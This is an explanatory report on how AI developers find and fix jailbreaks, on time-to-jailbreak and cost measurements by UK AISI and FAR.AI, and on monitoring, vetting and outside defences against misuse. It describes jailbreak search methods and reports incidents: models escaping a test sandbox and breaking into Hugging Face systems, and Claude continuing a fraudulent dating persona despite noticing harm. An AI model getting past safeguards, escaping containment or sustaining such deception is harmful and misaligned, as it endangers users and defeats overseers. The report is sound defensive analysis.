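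*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes the same weakness as a growing imbalance. An attacker learns a little about a filter's limits from each failed attempt, but the filter usually stays the same, so the developer gains nothing from the attacks it blocked or missed. In the paper's experiment, attackers who adapted defeated both of the unchanging defences the researchers tested. The researchers propose a defence that learns from each attack, which would at least let both sides improve.

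The best evidence that repairs can carry over to new attackers comes from Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues collected about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including only testers whose work had never been used to train a classifier. People tend to reuse their own tricks, so keeping all of a tester's prompts out of training makes the test stricter than keeping out only some. The best version of the linear probe, a check on Claude's internal activations that takes little compute, missed about 1.4% of the attacks. However, the attacks came from a fixed collection, and nobody had adjusted them to beat the probe.

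Human testers also found the systems harder to break after the redesign. In the first design, they found four jailbreaks that answered all the test questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model, which they estimated took an average of 27 hours each to find. They found one in the exchange classifier, which reads question and answer together, and it took 100 hours. They found none in the final system. These are very few cases, and the time needed didn't rise with every version. Serious flaws in the two-stage version took 33 hours to find on average, less than in the exchange classifier that came before it.

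Anthropic's engineers had to change the output filter's input. The old filter never received the question, and retraining it on thousands of imitations of the jailbreak would not have changed that. A developer may therefore gain most from a jailbreak by asking why it worked, even if blocking similar prompts is quicker.

Developers now search for failures on a scale no human team could match. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. One of its reference chips would take about 80 years to do that much computing. OpenAI also promised to keep searching after release, and to reproduce, block and retest reported jailbreaks.

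The effect of this search is less clear. OpenAI says it improved GPT-5.6's protection against the universal jailbreaks the search found. The next model, GPT-6 Astra, refused far more of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, but OpenAI attributes this to new training techniques. It has not separated the effect of those techniques from the effect of fixing known failures, so the improvement is only weak evidence for either approach.

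### From ten minutes to seven hours

UK AISI has the longest public record of outside experts trying to break leading models. It measures a safeguard by how long its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. In its most quoted comparison, UK AISI attacked two leading systems released six months apart, seeking help with biological misuse from each. Breaking the first took 10 minutes, because a publicly known jailbreak still worked. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, and the tester had to develop a new jailbreak.

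That is roughly a fortyfold increase. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of UK AISI's red team, gives the same figures and says he would have been very happy to hear of such a change six months earlier. He also calls time "a pretty rough metric".

Part of the increase may come simply from fixing known jailbreaks. If the first developer had blocked the public jailbreak, the tester would have had to find another, which would surely have taken longer than ten minutes, though we don't know how much longer. Even so, the example suggests that the easiest improvement for some developers is to block jailbreaks that anyone can find online.

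The fortyfold figure compares only two systems, so it doesn't establish a general rate of progress. UK AISI doesn't name either system or its developer. Two more comparisons that Davies gave in the same talk suggest that the choice of system and subject matters almost as much as the passage of time.

| What differed | Easier to jailbreak | Harder to jailbreak | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
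| Release date, six months apart (biological misuse) | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | 40 |
| Subject, within one model | 10 minutes (other harms) | 5 hours (biological misuse) | 30 |
| Developer, among the latest models | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |

If the two systems in the first row came from different companies, some of the improvement could reflect a difference between the companies. The second row suggests that choosing a model by its best result can be misleading, because a company may defend biology well, report that success accurately, and still leave most other subjects about as exposed as biology was in the older system.

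UK AISI thinks the differences come mostly from the effort companies put into building, testing and deploying defences. It tested the main alternative explanation, that smarter models recognise an attacker's intent and refuse on their own, by comparing models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition. The relationship was weak (R² of 0.097), so differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. More capable models did slightly better, but by far too little to explain a fortyfold change.

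The comparison is good evidence against waiting for smarter models to solve the problem. It is weaker evidence for finding and fixing specific failures, because UK AISI did not measure effort directly, and its idea of effort includes training on written rules and building new classifiers as well as repairing known jailbreaks. A supporter of general policies could cite the same comparison.

In more recent results, the time needed to develop a universal jailbreak has not kept rising, at least for hacking. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that UK AISI took six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. Hacking is harder to defend than biology because so many legitimate users ask similar questions, so six hours may represent more progress here than it would have in the earlier comparison. The attackers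 have also improved. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress, and a safeguard that takes the team six hours to break in 2026 might have taken it much longer in 2024.

### The objection that patching never ends

UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, including systems whose developers had already repaired earlier failures. Critics of fixing specific failures can argue that if there is always another jailbreak, a developer could spend years fixing them without ever being able to call the model safe.

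Tests that continue after a fix support the objection. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) put a small open model through two rounds of fixes and found that an automated attacker, retrained after each round, still succeeded in 39.4% of attempts, down from 48.4%. A small model with no separate filter is an easy target, so the leading companies' experience matters more, but it is not much more reassuring. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 reports that UK AISI found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them, but UK AISI still expected further testing to find similar methods.

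Finding a failure gives a developer something to fix, but it takes another attack to learn whether the fix worked, and that check doesn't always happen. After UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem kept UK AISI from verifying how well the final version worked.

Some failures may not be fixable one at a time. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, UK AISI describes an automated attack that beat filters at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute warns that better filters alone may struggle to stop the attack, and recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests. The discovery was useful because both companies developed specific countermeasures and because it showed that they needed another kind of defence.

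According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave in AI Frontiers, Google thinks that disclosure programmes, which let outsiders report flaws for a company to fix, are the wrong answer to jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies on the feedback tools inside its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that fixes require such efforts, arguing that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

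Peng and colleagues' results support that reply for known techniques and their close variants. Google has a stronger case on the underlying weakness, which nobody has removed from any leading model. These positions are compatible, since a company can retrain a filter this week and spend years changing how it trains models. But if the deeper repair takes years, a developer has more need to know which jailbreaks work in the meantime, so Google's premise doesn't really support its conclusion.

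Finding and fixing specific failures doesn't work for open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and run. Users can cheaply train away the refusals and leave out the filters. UK AISI notes that the developer can't patch these copies because it doesn't host them. Developers can use a jailbreak found after release only to improve the next model.

### Raising the attacker's costs

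Testers don't claim that they will eventually find every jailbreak, but their work can still reduce misuse, just as locks and passwords help without stopping everyone. If each round of repairs makes the next jailbreak slower or more expensive to find, fewer people will find one, and those who do will have less time for what they planned to do next. This is why UK AISI reports how many hours it takes to find a jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that FAR.AI compares models by what a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker, for the same reason.

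Seven hours is also how long the attack took an expert, and UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar one. Many novices would presumably give up, and the people a model could help most are often those with little expertise of their own.

A jailbroken model may also give worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 and found that its accuracy on a set of very hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. An attacker who can't tell good chemistry from bad would have trouble using such answers. But with the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI found, the model's answers were almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards, and Penligent reports that the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks also seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact.

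Making jailbreaks hard to find gives limited protection, because only the first attacker has to find one. Everyone else can copy it, as UK AISI's tester did in ten minutes with the public jailbreak. Seven hours of protection could shrink to almost nothing on the day someone posts the prompt online. Attacks stay difficult only if the developer finds out quickly and repairs the safeguard before the technique spreads. This is a stronger reason for continuous repair than any single time-to-jailbreak figure, and it makes the speed of the fix about as important as the difficulty of the attack.

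Gleave is one of the leading advocates of reporting and fixing jailbreaks, but much of his hope comes from defences that work on attacks nobody has reported. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the introduction to a podcast interview from July 2026, says he was fairly pessimistic until recently about defending models against people bent on causing maximum harm, but had become relatively optimistic that careful developers could contain the worst misuse. It attributes this change mostly to general safeguards, such as monitoring a model's reasoning and internal states, and to how well OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems resist requests about weapons of mass destruction.

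UK AISI makes the most careful version of the cost argument. It expects some misuse despite safeguards, because building a model with any given ability keeps getting cheaper and someone will eventually offer that ability without protection. Strong defences on the most capable and widely used systems can still delay that point. UK AISI calls the delay an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous ability and most attackers can't yet use it cheaply. Security teams could use that time to repair software with the same models that attackers would like to misuse.

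Finding and fixing jailbreaks in a closed model may limit misuse only for a short time. In late 2025, UK AISI estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. During those months, a developer that fixes jailbreaks can keep its own model from becoming the easiest source of help for attackers. Once an open model catches up, attackers can use that model instead of breaking the developer's safeguards.

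## The case for relying on monitoring and outside defences

Developers write rules and search for jailbreaks so that a model, or a filter around it, can detect harmful requests. Some researchers think this approach has limits, because many requests that lead to harm contain nothing harmful. The model lacks information about who is asking and what they will do with the answer.

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known version of this argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email to trick someone into opening a malicious link. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click, and a real colleague could send the same email. The danger is in the web page behind the link, which the attacker never shows the model, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing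 emails only by refusing to write any emails.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give other examples of how harmless-looking requests can serve misuse. Someone making a biological weapon has to obtain materials, keep cultures alive and spread the result, and most of the questions this raises are ordinary ones about synthetic biology. A propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading content on social media had 50 times the effect of false content, so even a model that never wrote anything false would be useful to a propagandist.

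None of this requires a jailbreak. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers may be able to fix jailbreaks, but even a perfect fix wouldn't stop a model from writing the phishing email, because the user hasn't asked for anything forbidden.

They make exceptions for a few kinds of output that are harmful however they are used, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which they want models to refuse to make. They originally included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person consented. A developer can still have a model refuse to generate any nude images, which they consider a worthwhile tradeoff, whereas refusing to write any emails would be absurd.

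The case for relying on monitoring and outside defences therefore depends heavily on how much legitimate use a developer must give up to block misuse. It is much stronger for phishing, where blocking harmful requests would mean refusing nearly all similar legitimate ones, than for nerve agents. Few people have a good reason to ask how to produce nerve agents, and Anthropic's classifiers have blocked most such requests while refusing very little ordinary traffic.

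In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor write that giving a model the missing context through wider access to information about users would create new ways to steal personal data. It would also break a basic rule of computer security, that a program should have only the access it needs. They accept that this access would make users' intent easier to judge. They don't want developers to abandon refusal training, because they think it slows down casual attackers.

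Their 2024 essay recommends putting most protection where attackers use a model's output, and judging each new model by the risk it adds beyond what people can already do. They think any model can be misused, so red teams should stop testing for that and instead find out what attackers will soon be able to do, then warn the people who must defend against it. They say outsiders should lead this work, because a developer that showed its own model could automate an attack it had no way to prevent would have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

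### What an account reveals

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that finding misuse afterwards is far easier than judging each request as it arrives. An investigator can read hundreds of requests from one account, take as long as necessary, and compare them with what later happened, such as a wave of identical posts on social media.

A small calculation shows how much the extra requests can help. Suppose one user in 10,000 is planning to break into a network, and that a certain kind of question is twice as likely to come from such a user as from anyone else. After n questions that each count as independent evidence, the odds that the user is an attacker are

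odds = (1 / 9,999) × 2ⁿ

One question raises the odds to about 1 in 5,000, too low to justify blocking anyone, but twenty questions raise them to about 100 to 1 in favour. The true gain is smaller because real questions are not independent, since a security consultant asks much the same sequence of questions as a burglar. Still, by combining evidence across requests, monitoring can catch a harmful project split into harmless ones.

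Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, describe a real case in which the overall pattern of an attack mattered more than the individual techniques. They scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, rating each from 0 to 100 on the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the impact. An espionage group received the maximum score. It had used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue of attacks, and dozens of medium-risk accounts had each used about as many. The group differed because it had connected the techniques so that Claude carried out long stretches of the intrusion with little human direction.

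Fraud can be even harder to recognise from inside a conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas run by Claude talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the payments. In a few sampled exchanges, Claude identified harm in its reasoning but stayed in character, so better training might have prevented some of the fraud.

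Investigators also need old records, because they can check a tip about an account's past activity only if the developer has kept the conversations. Anthropic considers data retention one of the conditions for offering advanced biology help safely, and reports that researchers linked to hostile states have exploited arrangements under which it stores no data.

### Vetting users and banning them

Monitoring does not help much when a bank hires a consultant to attack its network, because even after twenty requests the consultant may look exactly like a criminal. Checking the consultant's identity, employer and contract would help far more, and a developer can do that before offering the riskiest abilities. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program does this for security professionals whose work the filters would otherwise block.

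Two biology cases explain why Anthropic wants more of this. One researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom toxins, along with software to optimise them. The stated aim was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but the same tools could have produced incapacitating agents. Another researcher worked on redesigning toxins and told Claude to describe them vaguely. Anthropic's biology classifier let most of the work through, as intended, because Anthropic had built it to stop novices making known weapons, not to judge research on new compounds. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't allow the benefits and prevent the harm when both come from the same work, and that it can safely offer such abilities only to trusted users. Anthropic is one of the main developers of classifiers, and it now largely agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about this kind of research.

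Vetting establishes who holds an account, but someone else may be using it. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked political parties and media for a month using access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity appeared to come from those customers. Another account, used to draft a grant application for research on viruses related to smallpox, belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

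Bans have a similar weakness. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic can now demand identity checks when an account appears to be resold or used from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail them. This makes accounts harder to replace, though criminals who already steal keys and identities will presumably try to steal verified accounts.

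### Defences at the target

An email scanner can block a phishing link no matter who or what wrote the message. A software patch closes a hole whether the attacker found it with Claude, with another company's model or by hand. These defences don't depend on anyone working out a user's intentions, and they protect against misuse of models whose developers have no safeguards.

Kapoor and Narayanan develop this idea, which they call "resilience", in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), also for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and they want rewards for reporting flaws to extend beyond technology companies' products. For biology, they propose better screening of orders for synthetic genetic material and tracking of dangerous supplies. They cite the early internet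 as a precedent. Self-spreading programs did billions of dollars of damage, and people responded by improving browsers, operating systems, testing and patching, without restricting access to computers.

Anthropic's case studies give some support to relying on outside defences. The hackers used stolen passwords, unpatched devices, exposed services and phishing, and none of the operations depended on an entirely new kind of attack. AI made the attacks faster and cheaper, but ordinary precautions would still have stopped some of them.

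In the same case studies, however, a Russian espionage group used AI to check whether security products had detected its malware, then to rebuild the malware until they no longer did. Defences that recognise known malicious files lose much of their value against an attacker who can do this continuously. Patches and strong login checks should hold up better, because rebuilding the malware doesn't reopen a vulnerability that has been fixed.

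The larger difficulty is getting anyone to strengthen these defences. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, calls for giving defenders advanced AI and lists decades-old problems, including insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that many hospitals and schools are under-defended and at real risk. They also acknowledged in their 2024 essay that defences outside the model impose a great cost on the rest of society, while developers keep the profits.

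### OpenAI's layers

*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, 2026, describes how the company combines these measures in four layers. Alignment trains the model to behave as its developers intend. Sandboxing limits the files, tools and networks the model can reach. Blocking safeguards stop dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring looks for anything the other layers missed.

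OpenAI had tightened its requirements after an incident in July, when its models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of the document therefore covers models that misbehave without a malicious user. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

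OpenAI changes which layers of defence it relies on as a model moves from research to public release, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. During research, when OpenAI can't yet trust the model's training, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Employees then use the model outside the isolated environment, with alignment training, classifiers and monitoring as safeguards. After public release, OpenAI relies on alignment, classifiers and investigation after the fact. AI agents and human reviewers look for users involved in hacking, biological weapons or copying the model, and can combine evidence from several accounts. OpenAI also limits some of its models' strongest abilities to vetted users, through the programmes Daybreak for cyber defenders and Rosalind for life scientists.

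Narayanan and Kapoor recommended putting most protection against misuse outside the model, while OpenAI relies more on the model's own training at public release than it does during research. But OpenAI's arrangement does include the information that Narayanan and Kapoor said a model lacks.

Account checks may also add more protection than another filter would. They can use payment details, location and timing, so their mistakes should overlap less with the filters' mistakes, but only measuring how often the checks and filters fail together would show how much less.

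### What documented misuse shows

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often real misuse needs a jailbreak. Guru and colleagues come closest to a broad survey, but they counted the techniques people sought help with, not how people got that help. Of the 832 accounts in their survey, 560 had used Claude to develop malware. Anthropic's rules forbid this, so its safeguards either failed or didn't detect what the users were doing.

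In several cases, the users did not need a jailbreak. The dating apps ran on ordinary role-play instructions, and the toxin researchers asked for things that the classifier permitted. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes accounts, probably Chinese, that wrote comments blaming data centres for higher electricity prices, a complaint that many real people also post. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), accounts behind a Russian operation in Latin America mainly wrote internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material.

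Other users did have to get past safeguards. One AI company tried more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to make Claude reveal its private reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a much larger copying campaign. Jailbreak testing matters in cases like this, because finding and closing those gaps first would have made the campaign harder.

Safeguards on the model also affected which models people used. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable 5 and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model because it considered their safeguards weaker. A researcher planning work on potential pandemic flu used two of Anthropic's least capable models because classifiers blocked such work on the more capable ones. Anthropic estimates that the two models gave limited and mostly clerical help. These cases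 count against the strongest version of the third position, because filters that screened requests reduced what determined users could get.

The first clue to misuse often came from outside the conversations with the model. Researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, tipped off Anthropic about an account producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with an inquiry into AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a fake research institute. In a third case, Anthropic's investigators used shared web hosting to trace about 70 supposedly independent news sites to one account, run by a French advertising agency. For the 832 hacking accounts, Guru and colleagues credit both automated safeguards and human investigation.

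Developers nearly always responded with a ban, usually along with warnings to other companies or the authorities. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI also blocked new registrations when it acted against a scam operation in Cambodia. A ban stops someone from using that company's model, but it doesn't necessarily end the operation. The dating-app studio was already using models from several providers, so Anthropic had to share its findings with other developers.

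Some of these bans came early enough to matter. The French agency's sites had published at least 8,913 articles, but most of those that Anthropic identified had attracted little visible engagement. OpenAI acted later against the Russian operation in Latin America, which it rated Category 5 on a six-level scale of reach, the first it had disrupted at that level.

All this evidence comes from misuse that somebody noticed. Jailbreaks are least likely to appear in a threat report when no monitor recognises the answers as harmful, so a shortage of jailbreaks in these reports wouldn't show that they are rare. The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel, and Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify. They found that the share of accounts posing at least a medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of their year to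 56% in the second, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or its Mythos-class models. That may mean their safeguards worked, attackers preferred easier models, or Anthropic missed something. Readers can't tell from its report which explanation is correct.

### Objections and replies

Monitoring usually acts after the model has answered. Anthropic describes one attacker who used a stolen AI key for roughly three weeks, and another who went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. At that speed, a ban after a few days would come too late for the first victim, though it might protect later ones.

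Supporters can reply that many harmful projects take weeks, and that a developer may see the planning before anyone outside does. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the risk of suspension or prosecution may deter people. These replies are strong for influence campaigns, long frauds and weapons research, but weak when a single answer is enough to cause harm, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI also block some requests immediately.

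Better monitoring can shorten the delay but won't remove it. 日本時事新聞 reports that in September 2026, OpenAI's monitors took up to 15 minutes to notice that one of its research models had reached the internet. A person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI controlled that model itself, whereas an investigator looking at an outside user's account also has to work out whether the user is doing anything wrong.

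The privacy objection is harder to answer. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It had to look at the innocent projects to find the worrying ones. It also says that researchers inadvertently disclose secrets to Claude, and that AI companies will learn things about threats that even governments don't know. An investigator tracking a weapons programme would welcome that information, but the same records could expose a journalist's sources or a dissident's plans if someone stole them or a court demanded them.

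Developers can make monitoring less intrusive. Anthropic summarises conversations before analysing accounts, so people need to read fewer conversations. A developer could also keep records for a shorter time or only for its most dangerous models. Verified access would allow closer monitoring of a small group that had agreed to it. But investigators can't use conversations that a developer has deleted, so some conflict between privacy and detection will remain.

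Finally, account checks and bans do nothing about a model that someone runs on their own computer. Narayanan and Kapoor partly address this by arguing that any company hosting an open or closed model for others should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. That would cover people who rent access to an open model, but not those who run one on their own hardware.

Kapoor and Narayanan also rely on defences at the likely targets of attacks, such as hospitals and power companies. They accept that restricting the most capable models might help in the short run, but because open models are only months behind, they think the urgent task is to prepare for when everyone has the same abilities. Critics could fairly object that these organisations won't fix in a few months what they have neglected for years, and Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim that they will without help. Resilience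 needs new laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and they concede that the US federal government is not known for being good at any of these.

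## Whether a model's policy predicts how it holds up under attack

The makers of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all publish usage policies, and outside testers have attacked models from all four companies. Comparing the policies with the test results can show whether stricter rules go with greater resistance to misuse. If a company's rules determined how well its model resisted misuse, anyone could compare models by reading the policies.

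### What four companies forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the longest list of prohibitions. It bans work on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and on explosives, and separately bans making a dangerous agent deadlier, easier to spread or harder to detect. Eight more bans cover attacks on computers and networks. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit much the same activities in two lines, one against developing, buying or using weapons of any kind and one against breaking into or damaging other people's systems.

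The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), which covers Grok, forbids hacking and developing "bioweapons, chemical weapons, or weapons of mass destruction." Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans malware, phishing and help with terrorism or illegal activity, but doesn't mention weapons by name. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* list guides for building weapons among the things Gemini should not produce.

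| Company | Weapons | Hacking | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Long list, including making biological or chemical agents more dangerous | Eight specific bans | Banned without Anthropic's permission |
| OpenAI | One line covering all weapons | One line | Banned, along with unsolicited safety testing |
| Google | Named only in the Gemini app guidelines | Malware, phishing and disrupting services | Banned |
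| SpaceXSI | Biological, chemical and mass-destruction weapons | Hacking and espionage | Banned outside official red-teaming or without written consent |

The four companies' policies differ more in their exceptions than in their bans. Anthropic exempts authorised security work, OpenAI may approve particular partners for otherwise forbidden uses, and Google may allow educational, scientific or artistic uses, or any use whose public benefits substantially outweigh the harm. But none of the four allows an ordinary customer to get help with a nerve agent or with breaking into a stranger's network.

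Three of these policies took effect after the most useful comparison of the four companies' models, in July 2026, but the main bans are older. *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), from the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, records that in spring 2026 Anthropic already banned developing biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic added its section on computer attacks in September 2025. An earlier version of xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* contained the current weapons ban, and OpenAI's list of recent changes includes none to its rules on weapons or hacking.

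Companies had broadly agreed on what to ban for some time. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compared eight government documents from the European Union, the United States and China with 16 policies from nine companies, which the researchers grouped into 13 sets. More than ten of the 13 sets covered each of the three main kinds of computer attack, which expose information, alter it or block access to it. The details varied much more. Every company banned harassment, but none listed more than six of the 11 forms of it that the researchers found across all the policies.

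Governments were often vaguer than companies. The researchers found 23 broad categories of risk in the EU's two main laws on the subject, but the AI Act set mandatory requirements for only seven.

They also warned that a policy's coverage doesn't measure how hard a company works to prevent misuse. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's policy covered the most categories, partly because DeepSeek was the only company in the study operating in all three jurisdictions. Two years later, the testers at FAR.AI used a jailbroken DeepSeek model to help write the harmful requests for their own study. DeepSeek lets anyone download that model, so it could do little to stop them, whatever its policy prohibited.

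A related test, *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), used prompts built from the categories in these policies. Refusal rates ranged from 89% for the strictest model to 15% for the most permissive. These models are now old, but they differed widely in how they treated requests that most companies' rules forbade.

### FAR.AI's test of four models

Timm and colleagues compared Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. They tested Gemini in the week of June 29, 2026, and the other three in the week of July 13. They used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. Half were for dangerous technical detail, with no stated purpose, and the other half made the harmful intent obvious. Two specialists rated each technical request to check that it was realistic and had little legitimate use.

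The researchers gave each model every request ten times without a jailbreak, to see what would happen if someone kept asking. They also asked the models to classify the requests as harmful or harmless. The four models rated every request harmful, except for one about explosives that Grok 4.5 rated harmless. The researchers counted a blocked classification as a "harmful" rating, so Fable 5's perfect score may partly reflect its filters. Without a jailbreak, then, the four systems treated these requests much as their makers' policies would require.

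The researchers assembled 1,000 attacks at random from 67 known components, most of them adapted from public sources, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they filtered the attacks in stages. To count as a universal jailbreak, an attack had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 75% of all 72.

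| Model | Requests answered with no jailbreak (of 360) | Universal jailbreaks, random search (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided (of 500) | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered one request when nobody was attacking them. No attack worked as a universal jailbreak on Sol, but nearly half of the expert's attacks did on Gemini in at least one domain. A test of how well the models followed their rules in ordinary use would have rated them equally safe.

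The expert pool was half the size of the random one, so the raw counts understate how much expertise helped. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, against 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. But the expert's higher success rates mostly came from the same weak points that the random attacks found. Across the ten combinations of these two models and the five domains, the success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means the same order. Either company could have found its weakest domains with an inexpensive random search.

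The costs of $58 and $278 are the amount spent on each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. The researchers found no universal jailbreaks for the two stronger models, so they estimated a minimum cost instead.

Timm and colleagues also made a more careful estimate, which can be written roughly as

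cost ≈ price per request × requests per attack × attacks tried before one works

A sensible attacker would first try each attack on eight requests, and continue to 103 only if at least half succeeded. A reliable result requires all 103. If s is the share of attacks that pass this first check, the average number of requests per attack is 8 + 95s. If one attack in 20 passes, that is about 13 requests instead of 103. The estimate also adjusts for near-copies of the same jailbreak, since ten versions of one idea give an attacker fewer chances than ten different ideas. By this estimate, a universal jailbreak cost between $102 and $206 on Grok and between $307 and $581 on Gemini, depending on the domain. Changing the assumptions changed the prices but not the ranking of the models.

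FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, simplifies some of these results. It says the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 drew out harmful information in every domain, but the technical report counts any jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and none was universal for biology. The announcement also lists cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24, but in the more careful estimate, cyber was the most expensive of the four domains where Grok had universal jailbreaks.

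### One policy, different results

Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, but it found them for Grok and Gemini in every other domain, even though each company's policy was the same across domains. SpaceXSI bans biological and chemical weapons in the same line, yet chemistry was the easiest domain to break on Grok by the more careful estimate.

The companies' filters are a likely explanation. Timm and colleagues recorded how often each system blocked a plain request before the model began to answer. The table averages results across the two kinds of request and uses the more careful cost estimate.

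| Domain | Grok 4.5: blocked | Grok 4.5: cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost | GPT-5.6 Sol: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82% | None found | 99% | None found | 90% |
| Chemical | 39% | $102 | 1% | $307 | 1% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | $136 | 0% | $393 | 11% |
| Explosives | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 | 8% |
| Cyber | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 | 88% |

Grok and Gemini resisted attacks best in biology, where their systems blocked most requests outright. Fable 5, whose system blocked every plain request in all five domains, had no universal jailbreaks.

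But early blocking can't be the whole explanation. Sol's system let nearly all the chemistry requests through to the model, yet Sol had no universal jailbreak for chemistry. Something later in OpenAI's system must have stopped the attacks, either the model's training or a check on its answers. The blocking rates were also measured on plain requests, and a filter that catches a plain request may miss the same request inside a jailbreak.

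Grok 4.5 held up better than its predecessor, Grok 4.3, only in biology. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many or more, and random search found more on the newer model overall. The company may have improved the biology results by adding a biology filter, retraining the model or blocking particular attacks.

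### A minimum standard built from other companies' defences

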